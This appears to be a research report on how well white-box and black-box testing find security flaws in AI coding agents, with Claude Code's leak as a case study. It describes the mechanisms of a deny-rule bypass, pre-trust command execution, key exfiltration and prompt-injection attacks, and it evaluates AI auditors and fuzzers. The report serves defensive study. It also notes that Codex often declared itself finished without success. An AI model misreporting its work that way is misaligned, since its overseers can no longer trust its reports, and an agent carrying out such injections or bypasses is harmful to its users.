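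Readable copies of Claude Code's source existed before this leak. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the source had also leaked just over a year earlier. The developer Geoffrey Huntley had also published a readable reconstruction of an early version. But such copies go out of date quickly. Anthropic released seven versions of Claude Code in the first nine days of April 2026.

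### The deny rules that Claude Code skipped

On April 2, the security firm Adversa AI published its finding about users' "deny" rules for shell commands. A model can join many commands into one line, and Claude Code checked each one separately. According to Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, this made the interface freeze on complex lines, so Anthropic's engineers limited how many commands the program would check. When a line exceeded the limit, Claude Code skipped the deny rules and asked the user whether to run it.

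The engineers reasoned in a code comment that real users don't write such long lines, and that asking is a "safe default". However, the model writes most of the commands in a coding agent, and a malicious project can influence them through prompt injection. Asking is also a poor substitute for a deny rule, since the user has already decided to refuse the command.

People may not read permission prompts carefully, either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of them, and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Most of the prompts were presumably harmless, so that figure doesn't show how often users would approve a dangerous command. Adversa adds that some automated setups approve these prompts with nobody watching.

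The leaked source also contained a newer, safer parser that applied the deny rules before giving up on a long line, but Anthropic hadn't turned it on in public releases. Adversa's preferred fix uses the same order. Comparing commands with the deny rules is quick, so the program can check the whole line against them and limit only the slower analysis.

The engineers were trying to fix a frozen interface, and comparing a command with a list of rules doesn't require a model. Both facts undercut Adversa's headline, which attributes the flaw to the cost of tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when people use a model.

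Claude refused some of Adversa's test requests because they were obviously malicious. SecurityWeek quotes Adversa as welcoming this extra layer of defense but warning that an attack disguised as ordinary build instructions might get past it.

On April 4, Adversa added that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, but the evidence for this is thin. Anthropic dates that release April 1, the day before Adversa's post. Adversa takes the phrase "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation" as a description of the fix, but the release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, use it in an item about PowerShell. Adversa's finding concerns Bash, a different shell. Anthropic may have fixed both and mentioned only PowerShell.

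The notes for version 2.1.98, from April 9, are clearer about Bash. Anthropic fixed a bug where some compound commands triggered a prompt when a deny rule should have blocked them, and another that let compound commands skip required prompts. Both bugs are related to the limit that Adversa described, but the notes don't mention that limit.

### How researchers found earlier flaws

Four flaws that became public before the leak show what outsiders could do without the original source.

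| Flaw | What went wrong | How the researchers worked | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54795 | An approved command could carry an unapproved one with it | Unpacked and read the compressed code, then experimented | 1.0.20 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | A project could run commands before the user had agreed to trust it | Read the documentation and tried out settings | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2025-59829 | A deny rule for a file didn't cover links to that file | Unknown | 1.0.120 |
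| CVE-2026-21852 | A project could send the user's access key to another server before the user had agreed to trust it | Read the documentation and watched network traffic | 2.0.65 |

Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found CVE-2025-54795 by reading code. *InversePrompt* describes how Beber unpacked the compressed program with a free tool and asked Claude to explain the result. The unpacked code included the list of commands that Claude Code would run without asking, with the text pattern that each had to match. The list showed Beber where a mistake would matter, but Beber still had to make repeated attempts on the running program to find an input that worked.

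Beber had found a related flaw, CVE-2025-54794, by checking for a mistake known from another Anthropic product. Claude Code was supposed to stay inside one folder, but it compared only the beginning of each file's path with that folder's path, so a neighboring folder whose name started the same way would pass the check. The whole check is one short line in the unpacked code. Anthropic has fixed this flaw too.

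In *Caught in the Hook*, Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu (2026) of Check Point, another security company, don't mention reading any source code. They began with Anthropic's documentation for project settings. Anyone who copies a project receives its settings along with its files. One documented setting approved a project's outside tools in advance. When they tried it in a test project, a harmless program opened before they had answered Claude Code's prompt about whether to trust the project. This vulnerability is CVE-2025-59536.

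The researchers found CVE-2026-21852 partly by accident, through grey-box testing. They used another setting, which changed the address where Claude Code sent its requests to the model, to route the traffic through a program that let them read it. They saw that Claude Code was sending requests, each containing the user's access key, before the user had answered the question about trust.

Anthropic describes three reported flaws of this kind and says each had the same type of fix. Claude Code now waits for the user to trust a project before reading or acting on the project's settings.

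Nobody has published how CVE-2025-59829 was found. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) credits an outside researcher and gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.3 out of 10, but doesn't describe the method. The vulnerability database CVELogic also lists CVE-2026-25724, which looks like the same flaw and which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7. If so, either the first fix missed a case or a later change undid it.

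The compressed program was therefore enough to find some flaws, and finding others didn't require any code. The Check Point flaws suited outside testing because they involved documented features and had immediately visible effects.

### Could someone have found the deny-rule flaw without the leak?

A tester could probably have found this flaw without the source code. When a line contained too many commands to check individually, Claude Code displayed a message saying so. A tester who had set a deny rule and tried such a line would have seen this message instead of a refusal. The hard part was thinking of the test, because the limit wasn't a documented feature like the settings that Donenfeld and Vanunu examined, and few people would type such a long line by hand.

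The engineers had written their assumption in a comment next to the limit, so someone reading the source didn't need to figure it out. Adversa cites that comment, the file and line numbers, and an internal ticket, so it clearly worked from the leaked source. Compression normally removes comments, so a person who unpacked the program could still have found the limit and what happened above it, but would have had to work out why the limit was there.

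On March 24, before the leak, Rowan (2026) reported in *The Receipt Was Lying* that Claude Code failed to apply deny rules to ordinary combined commands. The post is a weak source because it comes from a personal blog and is written partly in the voice of an AI agent. It attributes the failure to a checker that didn't read the whole line, whereas Adversa describes a checker that examined every command up to a limit, so the two may be describing different faults. Still, the post suggests that someone without the leaked code had been testing nearly the same thing a week earlier.

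The flaw's age also matters. If the limit had been in Claude Code for a year without anyone reporting the flaw, that would be some evidence that the flaw was hard to find from outside. But the limit may have been new. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.73 includes a fix for freezes caused by permission prompts for complex Bash commands, which sounds like the problem that led to the limit. Given how often Anthropic releases updates, that version was probably only a few weeks older than the leaked one. If the limit was added then, testers had little time before the leak to find the flaw by any method.

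The attention the leak drew makes its effect even harder to isolate. According to VentureBeat, thousands of developers were analyzing the code within hours, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that people copied it more than 40,000 times. If as many people had spent those two days on the compressed program, some might have found the limit too. The case is good evidence that readable code can expose and explain a flaw quickly, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the speed came from the readable code rather than the extra attention.

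### Advisories before and after

The number of advisories for Claude Code, where a lasting effect might show up, did not visibly rise after the leak. The website goard, which displays data from GitHub, lists 30 advisories that Anthropic had published by June 25, 2026. Of these, 22 came before the leak, including 9 in the last three months, and 8 came in the nearly three months after it.

These numbers are too small to rule one out, however. If advisories arrived independently and at a steady rate within each period, 9 followed by 8 would be compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the underlying rate to more than a doubling. The real uncertainty is greater, because Anthropic often publishes several advisories at once.

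Publication also lags behind discovery. Anthropic published CVE-2025-59536 a month after Check Point reported it, and CVE-2026-21852 after nearly three months. Some of the advisories published after the leak must therefore have come from work done before it. According to CVELogic, three of the eight concern flaws that Anthropic had fixed before version 2.1.88.

The leak might have helped someone find the remaining five flaws, at least two of which were in the leaked version. GitLab describes one of these, CVE-2026-46406, in which a command for copying the agent's replies stored them in an unsafe temporary file. The other, CVE-2026-55607, is a sandbox escape on Apple computers that vuln.today lists as fixed in version 2.1.163. Neither source explains how the reporter found the flaw.

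The list also leaves out some of the most relevant findings, including Adversa's. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes three CVEs that followed the leak. Anthropic closed two of them as "Informative", and neither is on its list, although sec-certs' *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) rates one of the two as high severity. Anthropic also labeled Rowan's report about deny rules "Informative". Rowan quotes Anthropic's reply that deny rules are "not designed as a security barrier against adversarial command construction". If the quotation is accurate, it could explain why Adversa's finding has no advisory.

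The gap is clearest for shell commands, where Adversa found its flaw. Eight of the 22 advisories from before the leak concern mistakes in how Claude Code interpreted or validated these commands, but none of the eight from after the leak do. Yet version 2.1.98 fixed a Bash permission bypass that could have let an attacker run any code, and no advisory on the list seems to match it. The drop to zero therefore reflects what Anthropic chose to publish more than what people found.

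Researchers kept reporting flaws after the period the list covers. *SneakPeek* (Blanco, 2026) describes one in the desktop version of Claude Code that could expose a user's stored credentials. The security company Noma Labs reported it on July 4, and Anthropic finished fixing it on August 17. Measuring the leak's effect properly would require the date and method of each discovery, including those in reports that Anthropic closed without an advisory.

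## Can AI systems audit an agent's code themselves?

AI systems can audit an agent's code, though they miss many flaws. In the most direct test so far, an AI auditor located 72% of a set of known flaws in agents and confirmed 59% by attacking a running copy. Studies that gave AI testers the same tasks with and without source code found that the code helps, but most attempts still fail.

An AI auditor is a language model with tools for searching and reading files. It can use comments, documentation and function names to work out what a check was meant to do, while a rule-based scanner depends on patterns written in advance. This could help it find flaws that rules tend to miss, such as missing ownership checks. If the auditor can run a copy of the agent, it can also test suspected flaws.

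### Vulnhuntr's search through the code

The security company Protect AI released Vulnhuntr, an early AI auditor for Python programs, in October 2024. Its developer, Dan McInerney, explains in Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr* that a model couldn't process a whole project at once, and that irrelevant code made it more likely to miss real flaws or report false ones. Vulnhuntr therefore starts with files that handle input from outside users. The model requests the next function, class or variable it needs, and Vulnhuntr fetches that code, repeating this until the model has traced the input through the whole project. The model then checks for each type of flaw with a separate prompt.

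According to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024), Vulnhuntr covers seven types of flaw, rates its confidence in each finding and writes a demonstration attack. It doesn't run the attack, so a person has to check whether it works. Protect AI said the tool had already found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws, including some in GPT Academic, FastChat and RAGFlow, three projects built around language models. RAGFlow's developers have fixed the remote code execution flaw that Dark Reading describes.

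Protect AI had a commercial reason to publicize these successes because it sold security products for AI. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, bought it in July 2025 (*Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle*, 2025). A count of successes also can't show how often the method works unless we know how many projects were scanned and how many reports were false.

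### AgentXploit's three tests

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives much fuller results for an auditor made specifically for agents. The auditor, also called AgentXploit (as is an older black-box tool), has two parts, which both use OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex model.

The Analyzer searches the code for values that an outsider can influence and checks whether each one can reach a sensitive operation. It keeps a list of leads and writes its evidence in a report, so it doesn't have to hold the whole search in the model's limited working memory. For each suspected flaw, it records the entry point, the sensitive operation, the code that connects them and the conditions an attack would need.

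The Exploiter reads these records, attacks a running copy of the agent and revises the attack if it fails. It may read the code, but it has to attack through a channel a real attacker could use, such as a chat message or an uploaded file. A separate program, the verifier, checks for a specific effect, such as a change to a protected file, to decide whether the attack worked.

The researchers tested AgentXploit on 72 flaws that became public between 2023 and 2025, in 12 open-source projects. Ten are in OpenClaw. Each has its own verifier and comes with the exact vulnerable version of the software. The researchers included a flaw only if they could run the software, find the faulty code by hand and reproduce a known attack.

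There are three tests:

- **Analysis only.** The Analyzer gets the code but can't run it. It passes if it identifies the known flaw's sensitive operation and a suitable entry point.
- **Exploitation only.** The Exploiter gets a description of the flaw and a running copy, and has to make an attack work.
- **End to end.** AgentXploit gets the code and a running copy, but no description. It passes only if the Analyzer reports the known flaw and the Exploiter's attack satisfies the verifier.

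The table gives averages over three runs. A flaw is direct if the attacker's input enters through a channel such as a chat message, and indirect if it arrives in content that the agent reads. The last two rows are for Codex, a general coding agent, using the same model.

| Test | Direct flaws (59) | Indirect flaws (13) | All flaws (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
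| Exploitation only | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| End to end | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| End to end, Codex with its default limit | 40.7% | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| End to end, Codex with AgentXploit's token limit | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

### Locating a flaw and confirming it

AgentXploit had more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them. In the end-to-end run that Liang and colleagues examined in detail, it missed 20 of the 72 flaws. It found the other 52 and confirmed 43 of them, but couldn't make an attack work for the remaining 9.

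Those nine flaws were all direct, and the Exploiter failed on only about 5 of the 59 direct flaws when it had the researchers' description. Some of the nine attacks therefore probably failed because the Analyzer's record was a poorer guide than that description. An auditor can point to the right code and still leave out a detail the attack needs.

A better search alone might not have helped AgentXploit much with indirect flaws. It located eight of the 13 and confirmed all eight, so the paper attributes the other five failures to the search. But even with the description, the Exploiter succeeded on only nine or ten of the 13, so it would probably have failed on most of the five that the Analyzer missed.

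Detailed feedback from the running agent makes attacks more successful. Liang and colleagues also tested the Exploiter on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that specifies where the attacker can plant text. The Exploiter succeeded in 79.2% of cases when it could see the agent's responses and a record of the agent's actions, but in only 69.1% when it was told just whether each attempt had worked.

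Confirmation also makes the results easier to use. The researchers knew which flaws they were looking for, so they could pick out the right one from the Analyzer's suspicions, but a red team would have to check them all. Liang and colleagues checked all five suspicions for one project, OpenHands, and found that three were real security problems. That 60% precision is higher than the 12% of ClawAudit's rules on OpenClaw, but with only five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

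AgentXploit also reported eight problems that weren't in the benchmark, most of them ways to forge requests or inject commands. Not all of them are clearly flaws. For example, AutoGPT will copy any public code repository its model chooses, but its developers may have intended this.

### A specialized auditor against a general one

Codex had the same code and running copies as AgentXploit, but by default it often stopped early. In 92 of 216 runs, it reported being finished without having succeeded, usually with much of its token allowance left. With AgentXploit's token limit and instructions to keep going, Codex's success rate rose from 38.4% to 46.3%, still 13 percentage points below AgentXploit's.

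Even then, Codex used fewer tokens than AgentXploit, an average of 76,000 per attempt compared with 108,000. More tokens alone probably wouldn't close the gap in success rates, since Codex succeeded 45.8% of the time in another set of runs where it averaged 92,000.

AgentXploit's written records may explain much of its lead over Codex. For example, an old version of AutoGPT could attach its owner's GitHub credentials to a request to an address the model had chosen. Codex opened the file containing this code but moved on without reporting the problem, while AgentXploit recorded how the address and the credentials were connected. The two systems also differ in their prompts and in how they use tools, and Liang and colleagues didn't test the effect of each difference separately.

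The overall scores also depend heavily on one project, GPT Academic, which accounts for 22 of the 72 flaws. In the first run, AgentXploit succeeded on 86% of those 22 flaws but only 48% of the other 50, compared with 28% of the other 50 for Codex. Vulnhuntr had found flaws in GPT Academic too, so an AI tool may have originally discovered some of the benchmark's flaws. If so, the benchmark could be easier for AI auditors than a random selection of flaws.

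AgentXploit's lead might also shrink with newer models. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested an ordinary copy of Codex on 104 web security exercises without access to source code. Replacing GPT-5 with newer models alone improved its results substantially. Liang and colleagues tested only GPT-5.1-Codex, and OpenAI has since released better models, which would probably raise the scores of both systems.

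### AI testers with and without the source code

AgentXploit always had the source code, so its results don't show how much the code helped. Two other studies compared AI testers with and without source code, mostly on ordinary software rather than agents.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 132 known flaws that break an application's own rules, such as who may do what. In Graylog, a log management program, a user could create an access token for an administrator's account because the code checked whether the user could create tokens but not whose account each token was for. Graylog has fixed this. Such flaws resemble the authorization bypasses common in OpenClaw's advisories.

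Six AI systems each had one attempt at every flaw with the source code and one without it, and up to 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. In both cases they could use the running application. (The paper calls the tests with source code "greybox", but they count as white-box here.)

The average success rate was 11.1% without the code and 18.1% with it. All six systems improved, by 2.3 to 13.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gained the most, going from 11.4% to 25.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best system overall, went from 19.7% to 26.5%. Across all six systems, 22 flaws were found only with the code and 5 only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

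Sixty-nine of the 132 flaws were not found by any system under either condition. The most common cause of failure, in about 35% of unsuccessful attempts, was that the system didn't work out what rule the application was supposed to enforce. In other attempts, the system noticed the problem but didn't follow it up. For example, Kimi K2.6 read code in the task-automation program n8n that stopped a running job without checking whether the user had access to it, but it never tested whether one user could stop another's job.

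*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference. It gave five AI agents tasks involving 13 Android apps, with two attempts at each. The agents succeeded on 36 of 125 tasks (28.8%) without the source code and 41 (32.8%) with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The number of distinct flaws they found rose from 12 to 17.

The agents without source code could still take apart an obfuscated copy of each app, much as people studied Claude Code's compressed program before the leak. This might explain why the source code helped less than it did for Yang and colleagues, but the studies differ in many other ways. The agents with source code also had unrestricted internet access, which may account for some of the improvement. But Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests in 42% of Claude Opus 5's recorded runs and 25% of Claude Opus 4.8's, which could have hidden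 some of the source code's benefit.

### Are newer models better at finding flaws?

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially offered only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI found a clear gain in exploiting known flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

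The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 prominent organizations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits to fund the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Claude Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code by February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program library that other AI tools had already scanned.

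Better exploitation still helps an auditor, because a working attack shows that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. But better exploitation can't make up for a weak search for flaws. In AgentXploit's detailed run, even perfect exploitation would have prevented at most 9 of the 29 failures.

Epoch AI also noted that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code left the best models much room to improve. The benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October does leave room, since the best system succeeded in only 23% of attempts. However, they didn't test Mythos, and GPT-6 Astra's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts, so these results don't show how well the strongest models find such flaws.

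### The work of checking reports

MobileCybench (Zhang et al.) states that AI tools now report flaws faster than software maintainers can review them. HackerOne, which runs reward programs for reporting flaws, said in May 2026 that submissions had more than doubled since February. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments for reports in April. Even correct reports take time to deal with. Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 flaws fixed in a single Firefox release, compared with the 20 to 30 security fixes Mozilla was making each month in 2025.

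The share of false reports varies widely between systems. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 submitted an attack in only 6% of attempts, and 88% of those attacks worked as intended. MiniMax M2.5 submitted one in 46% of attempts, and 10% of those worked. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted one in 49% of attempts, and 48% of those worked. Some failed attacks may have demonstrated a real flaw other than the one being tested, so the failure rates may somewhat overstate the share of false reports.

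A low share of correct reports isn't much of a burden when there are few reports to check. Four of Mythos's five reports to curl were false, yet the maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were. Even a good auditor will have low precision when a project has few flaws left.

Maintainers could reduce the work by requiring a demonstration attack and testing it automatically. Automatic testing is harder for unknown flaws than for AgentXploit's benchmark, where each verifier checks for a known harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote 495 checks for general requirements instead of particular flaws. One checks that only Home Assistant's own app can report a phone's location to the home-automation system. It caught a previously unknown flaw, now fixed, that let any app on the phone report the location.

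Writing these checks took about 30 hours per app. The agents' successful attacks triggered only the app-specific checks, not the generic ones that look for problems such as crashes and leaked secrets. An AI auditor can infer the rules for what an application should allow, but a person may still have to confirm them before an automated check can test whether an attack breaks them.

### Flaws the model may remember

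AI auditors may do well on known flaws because those flaws appeared in their training data. Liang and colleagues tested this by renaming functions and variables, removing comments and moving files in the code for 20 flaws. The share of flaws that the Analyzer located fell only slightly, from 71.7% to 68.3%. But the changes left each program's structure and external interfaces intact, so the model could still have recognized some projects.

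Yang and colleagues disguised their applications more thoroughly, changing product names, web addresses and other identifying details. When they restored the names and version numbers for 20 flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. In about a quarter of the runs with the names restored, the system used prior knowledge of vulnerabilities in that product.

Some of this advantage would carry over to a real audit, where the auditor knows which product it is examining and may know how its features work. But remembering a published flaw wouldn't help it find a new one, and could mislead it. While testing Gitea, a program for hosting code, Kimi K2.6 pursued old, unrelated vulnerabilities instead of the flaw that was there. AgentXploit's scores therefore probably overstate how well it would find unknown flaws, though by how much is unclear.

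### Cost

In Vulnhuntr's instructions, Protect AI warns users that the tool could run up "hefty bills", but recent tests have been fairly cheap. Dhakal and colleagues paid about $28 for Codex with GPT-5 to attempt all 104 exercises. It solved 70, at about 40 cents per solved exercise. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that some versions of its agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. That test was on a university network and did not include a source-code comparison.

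Repeating a short attempt may be a better use of money than running one long attempt. A second pass through the exercises raised the number that Codex had solved at least once from 70 to 81. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues allowed up to an hour and $50 per attempt on ten flaws that no system had found, only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded. Five of those finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5.

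People's time can easily cost more than the model. In MobileCybench, 30 hours of work went into each app's checks. At $60 an hour, that would cost $1,800 per app, not including the time needed to review reports or fix flaws.

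## How much does an inside view add over black-box probing?

An inside view helps, but less than the best-known comparison suggests. In *VeriGrey*'s tests with GPT-4.1, a program that could see the agent's tool calls achieved 70.7% of its attack goals, compared with 37.7% for a black-box program given the same number of runs. Most of that gap came from the first program's better method of rewriting attacks, which needs no inside information. Nobody seems to have tested this more directly by having the same testers attack the same agent with and without its full source code.

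### What outsiders achieve

People who can't see an agent's code can still make it misbehave if enough of them try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition, with a $40,000 prize pool and 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including some on each of the 13 models.

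The success rate depends heavily on what one counts. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These attempts include experiments that participants ran before asking for a verdict. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted for judging, 13% succeeded. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, or 35%. The count by scenario is the most useful for deciding whether to release an agent, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

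These outsiders saw the whole conversation leading up to the planted text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, though they didn't see the full tool definitions. A stranger who emails someone else's agent would know almost none of this, so the competition was already close to grey-box testing. But each attack lasted only one turn, so nobody could build on the agent's reply.

Black-box attacks can also be automated. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer whose only feedback is whether each attack worked. It uses a language model to vary a collection of attack templates, and divides its attempts between templates that have done well and ones it has hardly tried. On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, it succeeded in 71% of scenarios against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 38% for the benchmark's handwritten attacks. Against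 a web-browsing agent running on GPT-4o, the figures were 70% and 36%.

Most of this improvement came from the starting templates. The preprint *AgentVigil* (2025) reports that the templates reached 63% on AgentDojo before the search began, and the search added only 8 points. The resulting attacks also didn't work well on every model. On new AgentDojo tasks, the five best attacks developed against o3-mini succeeded 4% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 8% for the handwritten attacks.

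Outside testers do less well against complete applications. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated red-teaming services, including Promptfoo and PyRIT, against ten open-source agent applications. Each service tried each of 46 scenarios three times, and their success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%. Together, the services succeeded at least once in 18 of the 46 scenarios. None succeeded in the 14 scenarios involving a banking assistant, a smart home or an agent that manages server clusters.

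Those three agents may still be vulnerable. The services were limited to either one piece of planted text or up to ten messages per run. In one banking run, planted text led the assistant to select the attacker as the payee. The test ended when the assistant asked the user to confirm, so the attack counted as a failure. The assistant asked because its prompt included that instruction. An auditor with the source code could check whether the program also blocks unconfirmed payments or relies on the model to ask.

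Chance also affects the results. Promptfoo failed in all three scored runs of a scenario where it had to get a confidential memo from an office assistant, but the paper describes another run in which it succeeded.

### A comparison with equal budgets

*VeriGrey* compares a grey-box program with a black-box program on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, such as booking travel or managing email. For each task, each program could run the agent up to 100 times to achieve a set of attack goals, 8.7 on average. A goal counted if the program achieved it at least once.

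VeriGrey, the grey-box program, records the name and arguments of every tool call. If an attack produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps the attack and makes variations of it. It makes more variations if the attack also triggered a new tool or a new step from one tool to another. The black-box program spends the same effort on every attack.

VeriGrey had a higher success rate than the black-box program with all three models: 70.7% compared with 37.7% for GPT-4.1, 47.4% compared with 36.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 81.7% compared with 67.6% for the open-weight model Qwen-3 235B. In each test, the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks, so the smaller gain with Gemini could mean that its agent was harder to fool or that Gemini was worse at improving an attack.

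A test on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, illustrates why tool calls are informative. For one goal, the agent twice accepted the planted instructions but failed to carry them out. A tester who counted only successes would have treated those runs as refusals. VeriGrey detected that the agent was trying new commands, and a later attempt worked. Overall, VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten goals, while the black-box program achieved six.

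Of the five hard goals, which involved files or settings outside the project folder, VeriGrey achieved four and the black-box program achieved one. Reading the code would probably have revealed part of the problem more quickly. Gemini CLI confined many of its tools to the project folder, but not its command-line tool, and someone reading the scaffolding could have noticed this without running the agent. They would still have had to test whether planted text could make the model use that tool. The researchers had also allowed all of the agent's actions in advance, whereas an ordinary user might have had a chance to stop some of these attacks.

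The inside view in these tests was limited and easy to get. Developers can record a Python agent's tool calls by adding one line wherever the agent calls a tool. Many coding agents display their tool calls, so an outsider may already have much of this information. The difference in access is larger for a hosted agent that shows only its final reply.

### Where the 33 points came from

VeriGrey has a record of tool calls, which the black-box program lacks, and a better way of rewriting attacks. In tests with GPT-4.1, the researchers switched off each of these features separately. The table shows the share of goals achieved.

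| Version | Easy goals | Medium goals | Hard goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box program | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |
| VeriGrey with the record but not the rewriting | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| VeriGrey with the rewriting but not the record | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| VeriGrey with both | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |

Removing the record cost 11.1 points. Removing the rewriting cost more than twice as much. (The paper gives this loss as 25.8 points, but the difference between 70.7 and 44.0 is 26.7.)

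We can also start from the black-box program and add each advantage separately. The record adds 6.3 points and the rewriting adds 21.9. The record therefore accounts for between a fifth and a third of the 33-point gain, depending on which way we count. The version with only the rewriting is in effect a black-box tester, and it achieved almost 60% of the goals.

The record matters much more for hard goals, which take more steps or involve more sensitive actions. On these goals, the record alone adds 2 points and the rewriting alone adds 10, but together they add 32. This is probably because the record contains little of use until the model begins to follow the planted text, after which it shows how far the model got. A red team that cares mainly about long, damaging attacks therefore has more reason to want inside information than the overall average suggests.

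The black-box program may also have been weaker than the best available, and a stronger one might have reduced VeriGrey's lead. AgentVigil's code wasn't public, so the VeriGrey researchers wrote their own program inspired by it. Theirs started from a single standard template, while AgentVigil's collection of templates beat AgentDojo's handwritten attacks by 25 points before any search.

Outsiders can also work out some inside information. *Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a black-box system that probes an agent to build a profile of it, then uses the profile to design attacks.

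### Weak attacks make defenses look strong

Testing a defense only with a black-box program can make the defense look more effective than it is. One common defense repeats the user's request to the model after every tool call. On a third of the AgentDojo tasks, it cut the black-box program's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's fell only from 69.7% to 65.2%.

A tool filter worked better. Before the agent starts, the model lists the tools it needs for the user's task, and the agent can use only those. This reduced VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4% and the black-box program's to 12.8%. It had little effect on ordinary work. With no attack, the agent completed 81.7% of its tasks, compared with 85.0% without the filter. A more persuasive attack can't restore a tool that was left off the list, which is probably why the two programs had such similar success rates. Someone reading the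 code can confirm that the scaffold enforces the list, but needs tests to learn whether the model chooses a sensible one.

These tests used the complete VeriGrey, so they don't show how much of its success against defenses came from the record. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites a study in which attackers with ample resources and full knowledge of the defense they faced broke most defenses based on prompts or filters more than 90% of the time. Source code can provide that kind of knowledge, but the resources may have mattered just as much.

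Access to a model's weights is a separate kind of inside view, and it doesn't guarantee better attacks either. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares a method that uses the weights with a black-box search, both on AgentDojo. According to *AutoDojo*, the black-box search did better.

### What happens with newer models

VeriGrey's lead nearly disappears with a newer model, because both kinds of attack mostly fail. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested VeriGrey and a black-box tool against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. At most 0.7% of VeriGrey's attacks and at most 0.3% of the black-box tool's attacks succeeded.

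The paper calls the black-box tool "AgentXploit", but this is a different tool from the white-box auditor of the same name that Liang and colleagues built in 2026. An early version of the AgentVigil paper was titled *AgentXploit* and had the same authors and results, so AgentVigil and the black-box AgentXploit appear to be the same tool, although ASPIRE's reference list treats them as separate.

VeriGrey's drop from 70.7% to less than 1% is large, but smaller than it looks, because the two papers measure success differently. ASPIRE counts the share of all attacks that work, while VeriGrey counts the share of goals achieved at least once. With 100 runs and about nine goals, a program could achieve 70% of the goals with only six successful attacks, which would be a 6% success rate on ASPIRE's measure.

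He, Mitra and colleagues also reran VeriGrey on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time using VeriGrey's own measure. VeriGrey achieved 67.8% of the goals, and its original black-box competitor achieved 49.6%. This 18-point gap is larger than the 11-point gap in the original paper, so the advantage on older models seems to be real. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the success rates are too close to zero to tell whether the record of tool calls still helps.

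The same paper introduces a tool, also called ASPIRE, which succeeded in 16% to 54% of its tests on the newer model. ASPIRE uses more inside information than VeriGrey. It starts from a description of the agent, its tools and the places where outside text can enter, and uses this to map possible routes from outside text to a harmful action. After each test, it marks how far the attack got and which routes seem blocked. Without the map, ASPIRE's success rate fell to zero.

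This result suggests that knowing how an agent is built can be very valuable if a tester uses the information to plan. But ASPIRE also wrote the user's request as well as the planted text, while VeriGrey and the black-box tool worked with fixed requests. Some requests give an agent more reason than others to act on what it reads, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the inside information from the value of choosing the request.

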